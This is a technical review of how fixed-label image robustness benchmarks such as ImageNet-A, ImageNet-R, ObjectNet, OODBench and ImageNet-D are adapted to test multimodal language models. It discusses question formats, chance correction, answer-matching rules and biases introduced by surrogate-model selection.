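# Adapting fixed-label image robustness benchmarks to evaluate multimodal language models

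## Fixed-label shift sets and the models tested on them

An image robustness benchmark measures how well a model that recognises objects in ordinary photographs still recognises them when the pictures change, for example when they are sketches or show a chair lying on its side. The best-known benchmarks share some or all of their labels with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and give each picture exactly one label from a fixed list. They date from 2019 and 2020, when the models tested were classifiers, which could only output an entry from such a list. A multimodal language model, such as GPT-4o or Qwen3-VL, takes pictures and text and answers in text. It may answer "a small brown dog" to a picture labelled "Norwich terrier", and the benchmark has no rule for deciding whether that is correct. To test such a model on these pictures, researchers have to turn each label into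 a question and each reply back into a label, and the score depends on how they do it.

### ImageNet and the sets built around it

The part of ImageNet relevant here comes from an annual competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version in use since 2012, which has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs, 50 for each class. The organisers took the classes from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific, and chose them so that no class contains another. For example, there is no "dog" class because 120 dog breeds are classes.

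To label the photographs, ImageNet's organisers searched the web for each class name and asked paid workers whether each picture they found contained the object. The answers were accurate (a check of 1,500 test pictures found five errors), but each question covered only one class. A photograph of a desk can therefore be labelled "laptop" without anyone recording the mug beside the laptop, and a model that answers "mug" is marked wrong even though the mug is there. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled 31,250 of the validation photographs and found that about 38% showed objects from more than one ImageNet class.

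Researchers usually use the validation photographs as the reference set, the familiar test set they compare a new one with. A shift set's labels match those of the reference set, but its pictures differ in source, style, pose or difficulty.

Of the shift sets, ImageNetV2 differs least from ImageNet. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built it for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by repeating ImageNet's procedure, with Flickr photographs from a similar period and the same instructions to workers. The accuracy of existing classifiers still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, which they attribute to slightly harder images. When they kept only the easiest candidates from the same pool, accuracies returned almost exactly to their old levels, so the cleaning step alone can produce a modest shift. A later estimate, which Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues cite in *The Many Faces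 of Robustness* (2020), corrects for statistical biases in how the set was built and puts the drop at 3.6%.

ImageNet-A, by contrast, deliberately selects for difficulty. For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded pictures from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo and discarded every one that ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, got right. ResNet-50 is therefore the surrogate model, meaning the model whose errors decide which pictures enter the set. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 passed this filter and 1,452 of those passed a second filter for variety. The researchers then picked 80 by hand. Other classifiers of the time also failed on the selected pictures (DenseNet-121 scored about 2%), while the researchers estimated human accuracy at roughly 90%. ResNet-50 fails on the set by construction, but for a model with little in common with ResNet-50,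 it is less clear what kind of difficulty the filter selected.

Two more sets change the style of the images. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, built ImageNet-Sketch by searching Google Images for "sketch of" each class name, in black and white only, and removing irrelevant results by hand. Where fewer than 50 sketches remained, they added flipped and rotated copies, so some classes contain near-duplicates. ImageNet-R, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collects paintings, toys, tattoos, origami and other renditions, mostly from Flickr. ImageNet excludes such renditions by design, since its annotators were told to collect only photographs. ImageNet-R also includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so similar results on the two sets are not quite independent evidence.

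In *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues controlled how objects were posed by having workers photograph them at home with a randomly chosen rotation, background and camera angle for each picture. The classifiers they tested lost 40 to 45% in performance.

| Shift set | Pictures | Classes | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | Recht and colleagues |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | Hendrycks and colleagues |
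| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | 1,000 | Wang and colleagues |
| ObjectNet | 50,000 | 313, of which 113 overlap with ImageNet | Barbu and colleagues |

ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R each use 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, chosen so that any mistake would be more serious than confusing a Norwich terrier with a Norfolk terrier; taking a Persian cat for a candle is one example. The selection for ImageNet-R also favoured classes that people often draw or sculpt, such as "strawberry" rather than "radiator", so a reference accuracy calculated on one set's 200 classes may not apply to the other's. In ObjectNet, 200 of the 313 classes have no ImageNet counterpart and hence no reference accuracy. According to *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), the 113 shared classes contain 18,574 images, a little over a third of the set.

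### How a model arrives at a name

The classifiers of 2019 had one output unit per class, and the answer was the number of the most active unit. Names hardly came into it. Contrastive classifiers changed that. The standard example is CLIP, which OpenAI presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021); SigLIP is a later model of the same type. CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers) and one that turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. Training on some 400 million pictures with their captions brings the vectors of matching pairs close together. To classify a picture, the tester puts each candidate name into a template such as "a photo of a lighthouse", computes the vectors, and takes the name whose vector points most nearly the same way as the picture's. In the notation of Xing, Wang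 and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, lightly simplified, the choice is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{k \in \{1,\dots,K\}} \frac{f(x)^{\top} g(T[c_k])}{\|f(x)\|\,\|g(T[c_k])\|}$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $c_1$ to $c_K$ are the candidate names, $T$ is the template, and $f$ and $g$ are the picture and text networks. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

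A contrastive classifier therefore always returns one of the $K$ names, however poor the best match. Its accuracy also depends on how the names are worded. Most datasets store a label as a number and keep the English names in a separate file, and CLIP's developers found many of those names "somewhat haphazardly" chosen. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine. The template alone raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging over 80 templates added another 3.5.

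A multimodal language model often starts from the same kind of picture network. Most current ones, according to *LRCP* (2026), join three parts: a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. LLaVA, the model that *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, used CLIP's own encoder and a single matrix as the projector. Qwen3-VL, as its developers explain in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), continues training an encoder from SigLIP 2 and passes the result through a small two-layer network, which compresses each two-by-two block of picture features into one vector. What happens next is simpler than one might expect. In the account that *A failure of Imagination* (2026) gives of an earlier Qwen model, the picture vectors go into the language model's context just as the vectors for words do. The language model then writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and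 the probability of a whole reply $Y = y_1 \dots y_L$ is

$$p(Y \mid V, P) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} p(y_j \mid V, P, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

with $V$ for the picture vectors and $P$ for the text of the prompt.

This product does not include a class list. A tester can write the candidate names into $P$, which makes them more probable, but every other string of words remains possible. The model can therefore give an out-of-list answer, a reply that matches none of the names although the prompt asked for one of them. Computing the probability of every candidate name and taking the highest rules this out. In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) tried this on ordinary ImageNet with two models from 2023. They found that it takes a lot of computation, because the model has to score every name for every picture. Most tests let the model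 write freely and process the text afterwards.

### The gap, and the part that luck plays

The usual measure of lost accuracy is the gap:

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy on the reference set} - \text{accuracy on the shift set}$$

in percentage points. Recht and colleagues print it as a column of their results: their best ImageNet classifier scored 82.9% on the old photographs and 72.2% on ImageNetV2, a gap of 10.7. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R the figure is 56.0.

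Accuracy on the shift set and accuracy on the reference set have to cover the same classes. ResNet-152, a larger relative of ResNet-50, gets 41.3% of ImageNet-R right and 93.2% of the ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes, a gap of 51.9 points. Recht and colleagues measured a ResNet-152 at 78.3% on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Using that figure as the reference would give a gap of 37.0 points, nearly 15 points smaller, for essentially the same classifier. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) restricts both the reference photographs and the permitted predictions to the 200 classes of ImageNet-R. Even when the classes match, the gap does not fully measure robustness, because accuracy on a shift set tends to rise with accuracy on the reference set. Measures of "effective robustness" try to allow for that.

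With a multimodal language model the question has to match as well, and short questions bring in luck. A blind guess among 1,000 names is right once in a thousand times; among two it is right half the time. Suppose a model knows the answer for a share $p$ of the pictures and guesses evenly among $k$ options on the rest. Its accuracy is then $a = p + (1-p)/k$, and solving for $p$ gives the chance-corrected accuracy:

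$$p = \frac{a - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

Guessing scores 0 on this scale and a perfect model scores 1. If a model gets 90% of the reference set and 80% of the shift set on a two-option test, its corrected scores are 80% and 60%, so the gap grows from 10 points to 20. With 26 options, the same raw scores become 89.6% and 79.2%, a gap of 10.4 points. With $k$ options, the correction divides the gap by $1 - 1/k$, so raw gaps understate the drop more on tests with few options than on tests with many.

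The correction assumes that a guess is equally likely to fall on any of the $k$ options, which is often false. A model that cannot tell a lynx from a Persian cat can still rule out "candle" and "lighthouse", so it guesses right half the time instead of a quarter. With $k = 4$, the formula then counts some of those correct guesses as knowledge.

### From one name to none

Researchers have converted fixed labels into several kinds of question, which differ most obviously in how many class names the model is shown. The examples here assume a drawing labeled "lighthouse".

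| Format | Names shown | Blind guessing scores | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question | 1 | 50%, if "yes" is right half the time | Is this a lighthouse? |
| Two options | 2 | 50% | Is this a lighthouse or a candle? |
| Multiple choice | 4 to 26 | 25% down to 3.8% | Which of these four is it? |
| Full-list prompt | every class, such as 200 or 1,000 | 0.5% or 0.1% | Choose one name from this list of 200. |
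| Open question | none | no fixed value | What is the main object here? |

Kisel and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL and three other models on ordinary ImageNet in three of these formats: four options, all 1,000 names, and an open question with a few sample answers to indicate the level of detail. Zhang and colleagues varied the length of the list, cutting it to 100, 20, 5 or 2 names, always including the right one. They used short lists partly because most public models of 2023 and early 2024 could take in only about 4,000 tokens at once, too few for ImageNet's thousand names.

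Whichever format they choose, researchers have to decide which names count as possible answers, how specific an answer must be, and when it is correct. The original benchmarks made these decisions for them. A classifier with 1,000 output units has a fixed list of names, which also determines how specific its answer must be, and its answer is correct when the predicted class number matches the labeled one.

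A tester first has to decide which class names to offer the model. On ObjectNet, the tester could reasonably list the 113 classes shared with ImageNet, all 313 ObjectNet classes, or ImageNet's 1,000, and the difficulty of the test depends on this choice. The wording of the names also affects the score. CLIP gained 2.3 points on ObjectNet when its developers used ObjectNet's own class names instead of ImageNet's. For a multiple-choice question, the tester also has to choose the wrong options, called distractors. If the right answer is one kind of tower, a candle is far easier to rule out than another kind of tower.

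The matching rule decides whether a piece of text counts as the label. Zhang and colleagues accept any reply that contains the label, a rule that would also accept "this is not a lighthouse". For the full list, Kisel and colleagues start with an exact match that ignores capital letters, under which "a lighthouse" fails because of its article. They also use an embedding mapping, which turns the reply and all the class names into vectors and assigns the reply to the nearest name. A strict rule can lower measured accuracy more on one set than on the other, which changes the gap between them. If a model recognises 90% of the photographs and 80% of the sketches, a rule might accept nine in ten of its correct replies to photographs but only eight in ten of those to sketches, perhaps because the model tends to describe the drawing before naming the object. The measured accuracies would then be 81%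 and 64%, and the matching rule alone would have widened the gap from 10 points to 17.

The third decision is granularity, or how specific the label must be. "Animal", "dog" and "Norwich terrier" can all be true of the same picture, but only "Norwich terrier" is an ImageNet class. Listing breeds in the prompt makes the required level clear. If the prompt is an open question, marking "dog" as wrong at least partly measures whether the model guessed how specific to be.

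## Labels turned into yes-or-no questions: Sketchy-VQA and OODBench

The simplest conversion puts the label into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is there a lighthouse in the image?" This fixes the candidate name and the granularity, and the matching rule only has to find "yes" or "no" in the reply. But because the question supplies the name, the model only has to decide whether the drawing could be a lighthouse. It does not have to come up with the word "lighthouse" or choose it over "windmill". A model that confuses the two classes may well answer "yes" to both names, which the tester can detect only by also asking about the windmill.

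### Two question sets from 2023

In *How Many Unicorns Are in This Image?*, Tu, Cui and colleagues (2023) built two early benchmarks by turning image labels into yes-or-no questions. For one, OODCV-VQA, they used labelled photographs from OOD-CV, a collection in which objects have unusual shapes, textures, poses or surroundings, or are partly hidden or in bad weather. A template turned each label into a question of the form "Is there a car in the image?" They tested 20 open models of the time on 1,400 such questions, and every model outside the MiniGPT-4 family scored above 95%. They concluded that these models cope well with unusual pictures.

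However, the correct answer to all 1,400 questions was "yes", so a model that agrees with everything would score 100%. At least two models seem to have done roughly that. When Tu and colleagues added a phrase that reversed the answer, such as "once the car has been removed from the scene", PandaGPT fell from 100% to 2% and Fuyu from 98% to 2%. Qwen-VL-Chat had a similar original score, 96%, but scored 99% on the reversed questions.

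The reversed questions do not measure the bias towards "yes" cleanly either, because a model can recognise the car but misinterpret the hypothetical. CogVLM, for instance, answered that there was a car in the image "after it has been removed from the scene". Wording can cause errors even on the plain question. LLaVA-1.5 answered that a photograph did not contain a car because it showed a racing car. The published accuracy also combines the 200 questions about ordinary photographs with the other 1,200, so the gap in accuracy between the two groups cannot be calculated.

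Sketchy-VQA uses line drawings from an older collection that gives each sketch one label. Tu and colleagues chose the 50 labels that are most frequent in English, such as "bed" and "chair", and drew 40 sketches for each. That makes 2,000 sketches, with 4,000 questions. A harder version uses the 50 least frequent labels, among them "boomerang" and "bulldozer". Here they reported the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right) with recall $R$ (the share of the questions calling for "yes" that get one):

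$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The best F1 score stayed below 70%, and scores were 4.4 points lower on average with the rare labels. Tu and colleagues take this as evidence that sketches contain too little information for the models. They may be right, but the F1 scores are hard to interpret. Each sketch has two questions, so one probably names the drawn object and the other names something else. If so, a model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 score of 66.7%. The models' scores were near-perfect on odd photographs and poor on sketches, and part of that gap could then come from the sketch set including questions whose answer is "no". Matching questions about photographs of the same 50 classes would have helped to settle this.

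### How OODBench sorts pictures and labels

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) asks everything twice to guard against the bias. Its labels come from four datasets in which annotators marked many objects per picture: COCO (everyday scenes, 80 categories), LVIS (everyday scenes, much finer categories), and nuScenes and Cityscapes (views from cars in traffic). Each test item is therefore a picture paired with one of its labels, so a single photograph can supply an easy pair with "person" and a hard one with "bottle". In ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, by contrast, the picture itself is unusual.

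Two surrogate models, CLIP and BLIP-2, do the sorting. Each computes a score $S(x,c)$ for how well picture $x$ fits label $c$, and then the lead of that label over the best of the other candidate names:

$$\Delta(x,c) = S(x,c) - \max_{c' \neq c} S(x,c')$$

A surrogate flags the pair if the score is below 0.05 or the lead is negative. Pairs that both surrogates flag form the hard-shift group, and pairs that only one flags form the simple-shift group. Randomly chosen unflagged pairs form the ordinary group. After checking samples by hand and capping the largest groups, Lin and colleagues had about 22,000 questions on simple-shift pairs and 18,000 on hard-shift pairs.

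As with ImageNet-A, the result depends on the choice of surrogate, and here the accuracy gap between the groups also depends on the threshold. With Llama-3.2-Vision on nuScenes, accuracy was 7.4 points lower on the hard group than on the simple group at a threshold of 0.05, but only 1.9 points lower at 0.01. Lin and colleagues preferred 0.05 partly because it separated the groups clearly.

### One question and its negation

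For each pair the model gets two questions, "Does this image contain a bottle?" and "Does this image not contain a bottle?" The bottle is there, so the right answers are "yes" and "no". What a model earns depends on whether it finds the object and on whether it takes account of the "not":

| Behaviour | Plain question | Negated question | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the object, heeds "not" | yes | no | 2 |
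| Finds the object, ignores "not" | yes | yes | 1 |
| Misses the object, heeds "not" | no | yes | 0 |
| Misses the object, ignores "not" | no | no | 1 |
| Answers "yes" to everything | yes | yes | 1 |

With paired questions, a model that always answers "yes" now scores only 50%, as intended. But the pairs also test negation and, oddly, a model that misses the object scores better if it also ignores the "not".

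The design also lets a model answer every question correctly without using the picture. Both questions name an object that is in the picture, so the model only has to treat the named object as present and handle "not" correctly. Asking about absent objects prevents this. *ORIC* (2025), another yes-or-no benchmark, does so with "no" questions that name objects missing from the picture but rated by CLIP as likely given the scene. Some of the 18 multimodal models tested on it struggled even though they excel on standard benchmarks.

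Lin and colleagues tested ten models from 2024 and early 2025. They report accuracy, recall and the Matthews correlation, among other measures. The last of these compares right and wrong answers of both kinds:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

$TP$ and $TN$ count correct "yes" and "no" answers, $FP$ and $FN$ the wrong ones. The result is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for answers unrelated to the truth. Since only the plain question calls for "yes", recall is simply the accuracy on the plain question. The accuracy on the negated question then follows as twice the overall accuracy minus recall, assuming that the ordinary pairs also name objects that are present. In percent:

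| Model | Group | Accuracy | Recall (plain question) | Negated question | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ordinary | 92.0 | 95.7 | 88.2 | 84.1 |
| | simple shift | 73.4 | 76.3 | 70.4 | 46.8 |
| | hard shift | 65.1 | 71.0 | 59.3 | 30.5 |
| Gemini | ordinary | 91.1 | 93.1 | 89.1 | 82.3 |
| | simple shift | 71.8 | 72.1 | 71.5 | 43.6 |
| | hard shift | 63.5 | 65.9 | 61.2 | 27.1 |
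| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | ordinary | 84.8 | 84.3 | 85.3 | 69.6 |
| | simple shift | 64.5 | 45.4 | 83.6 | 31.5 |
| | hard shift | 63.2 | 41.5 | 85.0 | 29.4 |

GPT-4o's accuracy was 27 points lower on the hard group than on the ordinary group, or about 54 points lower after correcting for chance. On nuScenes alone, its accuracies were 87%, 75% and 59%.

On the hard pairs, GPT-4o and LLaVA-NeXT score almost the same on both accuracy and Matthews correlation, but GPT-4o acknowledged the object in 71% of the plain questions and LLaVA-NeXT in only 41%. LLaVA-NeXT made up the difference on the negated questions, where it answered "no" 85% of the time regardless of the group. Since it also answered "no" to 58.5% of the plain hard questions, it must have answered "no" to both questions for at least 43% of the pairs, and it received half the credit for each of those pairs. Models can therefore also be biased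 towards "no" on this test, and accuracy does not reveal this. Recall on the plain question seems a better measure of whether the model still recognises the object, provided that other questions catch models that say "yes" too readily.

Lin and colleagues searched each reply for the keyword "yes" or "no", and this matching rule adds noise to the negated half of the questions. In one of their examples, a photograph shows a living room with a book in it. Asked whether the image does not contain a book, GPT-4o replied "No, the image does not contain a book", which has the right keyword but is false. In another example, the photograph shows a baseball player, and GPT-4o answered the negated question with "Yes, the image contains sunglasses", which is true but has the wrong keyword.

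### Asking for step-by-step reasoning

Lin and colleagues repeated the test, this time also asking the models to break down the information step by step. This raised accuracy on the hard pairs by about ten points for Gemini and InternVL2-8B, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 78.1% on the ordinary pairs and from 73.4% to 62.4% on the simple-shift pairs. Lin and colleagues suggest that on unfamiliar pictures the reasoning starts from a false assumption and then builds on it.

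Splitting the scores by question, with the same arithmetic as before, points to something else for most of these changes:

| Model and group | Plain question, without → with steps | Negated question, without → with steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, hard shift | 65.9 → 65.1 | 61.2 → 81.8 |
| InternVL2-8B, hard shift | 51.9 → 48.3 | 66.3 → 90.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B, ordinary | 84.3 → 84.7 | 85.3 → 45.2 |
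| GPT-4o, ordinary | 95.7 → 92.9 | 88.2 → 63.4 |
| GPT-4o, simple shift | 76.3 → 60.0 | 70.4 → 64.9 |

Gemini's and InternVL2's gains from reasoning in steps came entirely from the negated question, so the two models did not find more objects. LLaVA-NeXT's loss on ordinary pairs, where the unfamiliar-picture explanation should not apply anyway, also came from the negated question. Perhaps the models parsed the "not" differently, or longer replies more often contained a keyword that did not match their meaning, as with the sunglasses. GPT-4o's results on the simple-shift pairs are the exception. They worsened most on the plain question, so reasoning in steps does seem to have made GPT-4o overlook or deny more objects.

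### Small objects and objects at the edge

The hard group consists of objects that CLIP and BLIP-2 scored poorly. An object can score poorly because it looks strange, like the skateboard made of cake in one of the benchmark's pictures, but a normal-looking object can also score poorly because it takes up little of the photograph. A bottle on a distant shelf, for example, contributes little to CLIP's single vector for the whole image. The sorting rule makes this problem worse. As written, it flags every label that some other label outscores, and only one label per picture can score highest. In a photograph of a person at a table with a bottle, it therefore flags at least two of the three objects, even if all three are easy to see.

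Lin and colleagues deliberately include such cases. Their definition of a shifted pair covers objects that are present but not part of the main subject. Mistakes about these objects are one of the two main categories in their analysis of GPT-4o's errors. Their explanation is that training captions rarely mention such objects. For 50 open models whose training data they could inspect, they measured how often the accompanying text named the flagged object. In 49 cases the rate was at most 5%, even at the upper end of the confidence interval. This supports the idea that models learn little about side objects, but the objects may simply be too small to make out. Low caption rates would fit that explanation too, because caption writers tend to leave out small things.

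The results on LVIS fit either account. All ten models did worse than guessing on its hard group, and Gemini scored 35%. To score below chance, a model must fairly often answer "no" to the plain question and "yes" to the negated one, consistently reporting that the object is not there. Gemini's gap between ordinary and hard pairs was 52 points on LVIS, compared with 25 on COCO and 10 on Cityscapes. LVIS has the finest categories of the four datasets, so its labels may include many objects that are easy to overlook.

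Two checks by Lin and colleagues do not rule out object size as an explanation. In the first, they replaced CLIP and BLIP-2 with two other contrastive models, GroupViT and LiT, and the accuracy of four multimodal models on the COCO hard group changed by about two points at most. But GroupViT and LiT also score a whole picture against a name, so they may also give small objects low scores. In the second, they selected examples that were difficult for an object detector, and these included only 206 of the 5,079 hard COCO pairs. But a detector examines a picture region by region, so it may easily detect a small, sharp bottle that gets a low score from CLIP.

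*ORIC* (2026), the supplement to the later conference version of that benchmark, describes a selection procedure that explicitly uses size. It ranks the objects in a picture by area, keeps the smaller half, and uses a language model to classify each of them as likely or unlikely to be there, given the larger ones. Only the unlikely objects go into the "yes" questions, so a drop on those questions also mixes the effects of unexpectedness and size. To separate the two, a tester would have to compare expected and unexpected objects of about the same area.

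## A choice between two labels: ImageNet-D

Asking a model to choose between two names is closer to what a classifier does than asking a yes-or-no question about one name. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used two-name questions in *ImageNet-D* to test LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, another early open multimodal model, on the same pictures as 17 ordinary classifiers and three versions of CLIP.

ImageNet-D, from March 2024, has 4,835 pictures in the 113 classes that ImageNet and ObjectNet share. Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text, produced all of them from prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field", and the class named in each prompt became the picture's label.

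### Generated pictures that four models missed

Zhang, Pan and colleagues paired every class with each of 468 backgrounds, 47 textures ("A knitted backpack") and 32 materials ("A backpack made of leather"), making nearly 62,000 combinations. Varying these attributes alone left most pictures easy to recognise. CLIP ViT-L/14, one of the larger versions of CLIP, recognised 95.8% of the pictures with varied backgrounds, 94.0% with varied textures and 93.8% with varied materials. It scored 74.6% on ImageNet and 66.9% on ObjectNet.

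The difficulty comes from the next step, which kept only the pictures that a group of surrogate models got wrong. Three of the four surrogates were versions of CLIP: ViT-L/14, the same network at a higher input resolution (336 pixels), and one with a ResNet-50 image encoder. The fourth was an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier.

A filter like this also keeps pictures the generator got wrong, since every model fails to recognise a backpack that Stable Diffusion failed to draw. Graduate students therefore checked the pictures first, and 679 paid workers then checked the labels. For each picture, the workers answered whether they could recognise the object and whether someone could use the thing shown as that object. The second question matters for pictures such as a chair made of an unlikely material. Each batch contained control pictures, including one of a different object and two repeats, and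 the researchers discarded the answers of anyone who failed these. Agreement on a sample of the final set was 91%. In that set, 3,764 pictures vary the background, 498 the texture and 573 the material.

### Many names for CLIP, two for LLaVA

The classifiers, including CLIP, chose among class names as usual. Zhang, Pan and colleagues do not state whether the list had 113 names or 1,000, but a random guess would be right less than 1% of the time either way.

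LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 were instead asked "What is the main object in this image?" and chose between the true label and a distractor, the wrong label that CLIP ViT-L/14 rated highest for that picture. Both models kept to these two names in their replies, so scoring was simple. However, the prompt template lists the true label first, and the researchers do not mention shuffling the order, so a model's preference for the first or second option could have affected its score.

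The table gives accuracies in percent. The last column shows the gap between ImageNet and ImageNet-D after correcting for chance, which doubles the gap when there are two options. For CLIP, the column shows the corrected gaps for 1,000 and 113 names.

| Model | Names offered | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D | Raw gap | Chance-corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN101 | many | 62.48 | 42.89 | 21.96 | 40.52 | 40.6 to 40.9 |
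| CLIP ViT-B/32 | many | 64.06 | 43.67 | 21.61 | 42.45 | 42.5 to 42.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | many | 67.95 | 54.87 | 21.90 | 46.05 | 46.1 to 46.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 2 | 88.77 | 77.57 | 71.96 | 16.81 | 33.6 |
| LLaVA | 2 | 79.32 | 76.02 | 49.65 | 29.67 | 59.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 2 | 89.08 | 78.66 | 71.95 | 17.13 | 34.3 |

MiniGPT-4 falls from 88.77% to 71.96%, which looks mild next to CLIP's losses. But the chance correction for $k = 2$ gives

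$$p_{\text{ImageNet}} = \frac{0.8877 - 0.5}{0.5} \approx 0.775, \qquad p_{\text{ImageNet-D}} = \frac{0.7196 - 0.5}{0.5} \approx 0.439$$

so the corrected score falls from about 77.5% to 43.9%, a loss of roughly 34 points instead of 17. LLaVA's 49.65% on ImageNet-D becomes slightly less than zero. Its corrected loss of 59 points is larger than that of any CLIP version in the table, although its raw loss was smaller than all of theirs.

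The corrected column may still misrank the models because the correction accounts only for lucky guesses, and the two kinds of model also faced tasks of different difficulty. CLIP ViT-B/16 is right only if it rates the true label above every other name on the list, whereas MiniGPT-4 has to prefer it to only one. If CLIP ViT-B/16 had chosen between MiniGPT-4's two names, it would have kept all its correct answers and probably gained some. Its accuracy would have been at least 67.95% on ImageNet and 21.9% on ImageNet-D, and could have been as high as 100% on either. From ImageNet to ImageNet-D, its accuracy could therefore have fallen by as much as 78 points or risen by as much as 32. The published loss of 46.05 points doesn't establish whether CLIP is more or less robust than MiniGPT-4 on the two-name test.

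The distractors are also stronger on ImageNet-D than on ImageNet, assuming that both sets use the wrong label CLIP ViT-L/14 rates highest. On ImageNet, CLIP classifies about three in four pictures correctly, and for those the distractor is its second choice. On ImageNet-D, it misclassifies every picture, so the distractor is always its first choice. MiniGPT-4's gap between the two sets therefore reflects both harder pictures and harder distractors.

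### What selection does to the selecting models

Write $s_1$ to $s_4$ for the four surrogates and $t$ for the model under test. Leaving aside the human check, the accuracy of $t$ on ImageNet-D is a conditional probability over the pool of generated pictures:

$$\text{accuracy}(t) = P(t \text{ is right} \mid s_1, s_2, s_3, s_4 \text{ are all wrong})$$

If $t$ is one of the surrogates, its accuracy on the selected images is zero, as it is for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, and Zhang, Pan and colleagues sensibly leave the surrogates out of their results. If the errors of $t$ were independent of the surrogates' errors, selection would leave its accuracy unchanged. Models that share some of the surrogates' errors fall in between, so a low score can mean that a model is fragile or that it resembles CLIP.

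Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves a more general version of this for benchmarks that keep the items on which few models in a panel succeed. When the other members' results don't settle whether to keep an item, the benchmark drops it if the remaining member solves it and keeps it if that member fails. A model's own vote can therefore never raise its score, at least when the same answers are used for selection and scoring. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, being on the panel lowered a model's score by 4.07 points when the panel had eight members and by 0.39 when it had 96.

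The penalty also affected related models outside the panel. When half of an eight-model panel came from one family, the family's other models scored 0.66 points lower than with a more mixed panel. That effect is small, but three of ImageNet-D's four surrogates are versions of CLIP, and an image was kept only if all four misclassified it. Because these results come from programming tasks, they don't show how large the effect would be for images.

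Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found larger effects in an earlier study, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered four sets of language questions with each of 18 models. Filtering with a strong model lowered every model's accuracy, but nearly all models dropped several places in the ranking when the filter used the same pretrained model, and none rose. The choice of filter also changed the order of the other models. On some filtered sets, all the scores were so close that a few questions could change the ranking.

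In ImageNet-D's results, the three CLIP versions still beat all the ordinary classifiers, most of which score around 10%. Selecting images with a CLIP-heavy panel did not eliminate their advantage, though it may have reduced it. CLIP ViT-B/16 leads an ordinary classifier of the same architecture by 20 points on ObjectNet (54.9% against 34.8%) but by only 10 on ImageNet-D (21.9% against 12.0%). Choosing images that CLIP gets wrong would narrow the lead this way, but so would any test hard enough to push all the scores towards zero.

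### A wrong answer chosen by CLIP

The distractors bring CLIP into the test a second time. With $S(x,c)$ again standing for a surrogate's score, here that of CLIP ViT-L/14, and $y$ for the true label, the distractor is

$$d = \arg\max_{c \neq y} S(x,c)$$

On the two-name test, CLIP ViT-L/14 itself would choose $y$ exactly when $S(x,y) > S(x,d)$. Since $d$ is the wrong name with the highest CLIP score, this happens exactly when $y$ outscores every wrong name on the full list. CLIP ViT-L/14 would therefore score the same with two names as with the full list: 74.64% on ImageNet and 0% on ImageNet-D. For a model whose mistakes were unrelated to CLIP's, $d$ would be a fairly arbitrary wrong name and much easier to reject, so the test is hardest for models whose mistakes resemble CLIP's.

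LLaVA is the clearest candidate, because *Visual Instruction Tuning* specifies that it uses the CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder. LLaVA-1.5 uses the 336-pixel version, another of the surrogates, according to *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). MiniGPT-4's encoder comes from a different family, EVA-CLIP, but it is not independent of CLIP either. It descends from the family's original network, which Fang, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained in *EVA*. They hid 40% of each picture and had the network reconstruct the features that OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, the model used to choose the distractors, computes for the whole picture.

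Other evidence that multimodal models inherit CLIP's weaknesses comes from *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), which tested models on pairs of pictures that look clearly different but have nearly identical CLIP vectors. People correctly answered 95.7% of simple questions about these pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right, while most of the multimodal models did worse than guessing. The researchers sorted the questions into nine types, such as orientation and counting. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP tended to be weak on the same types as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. This supports inheritance, although correlations based on only nine points are rough.

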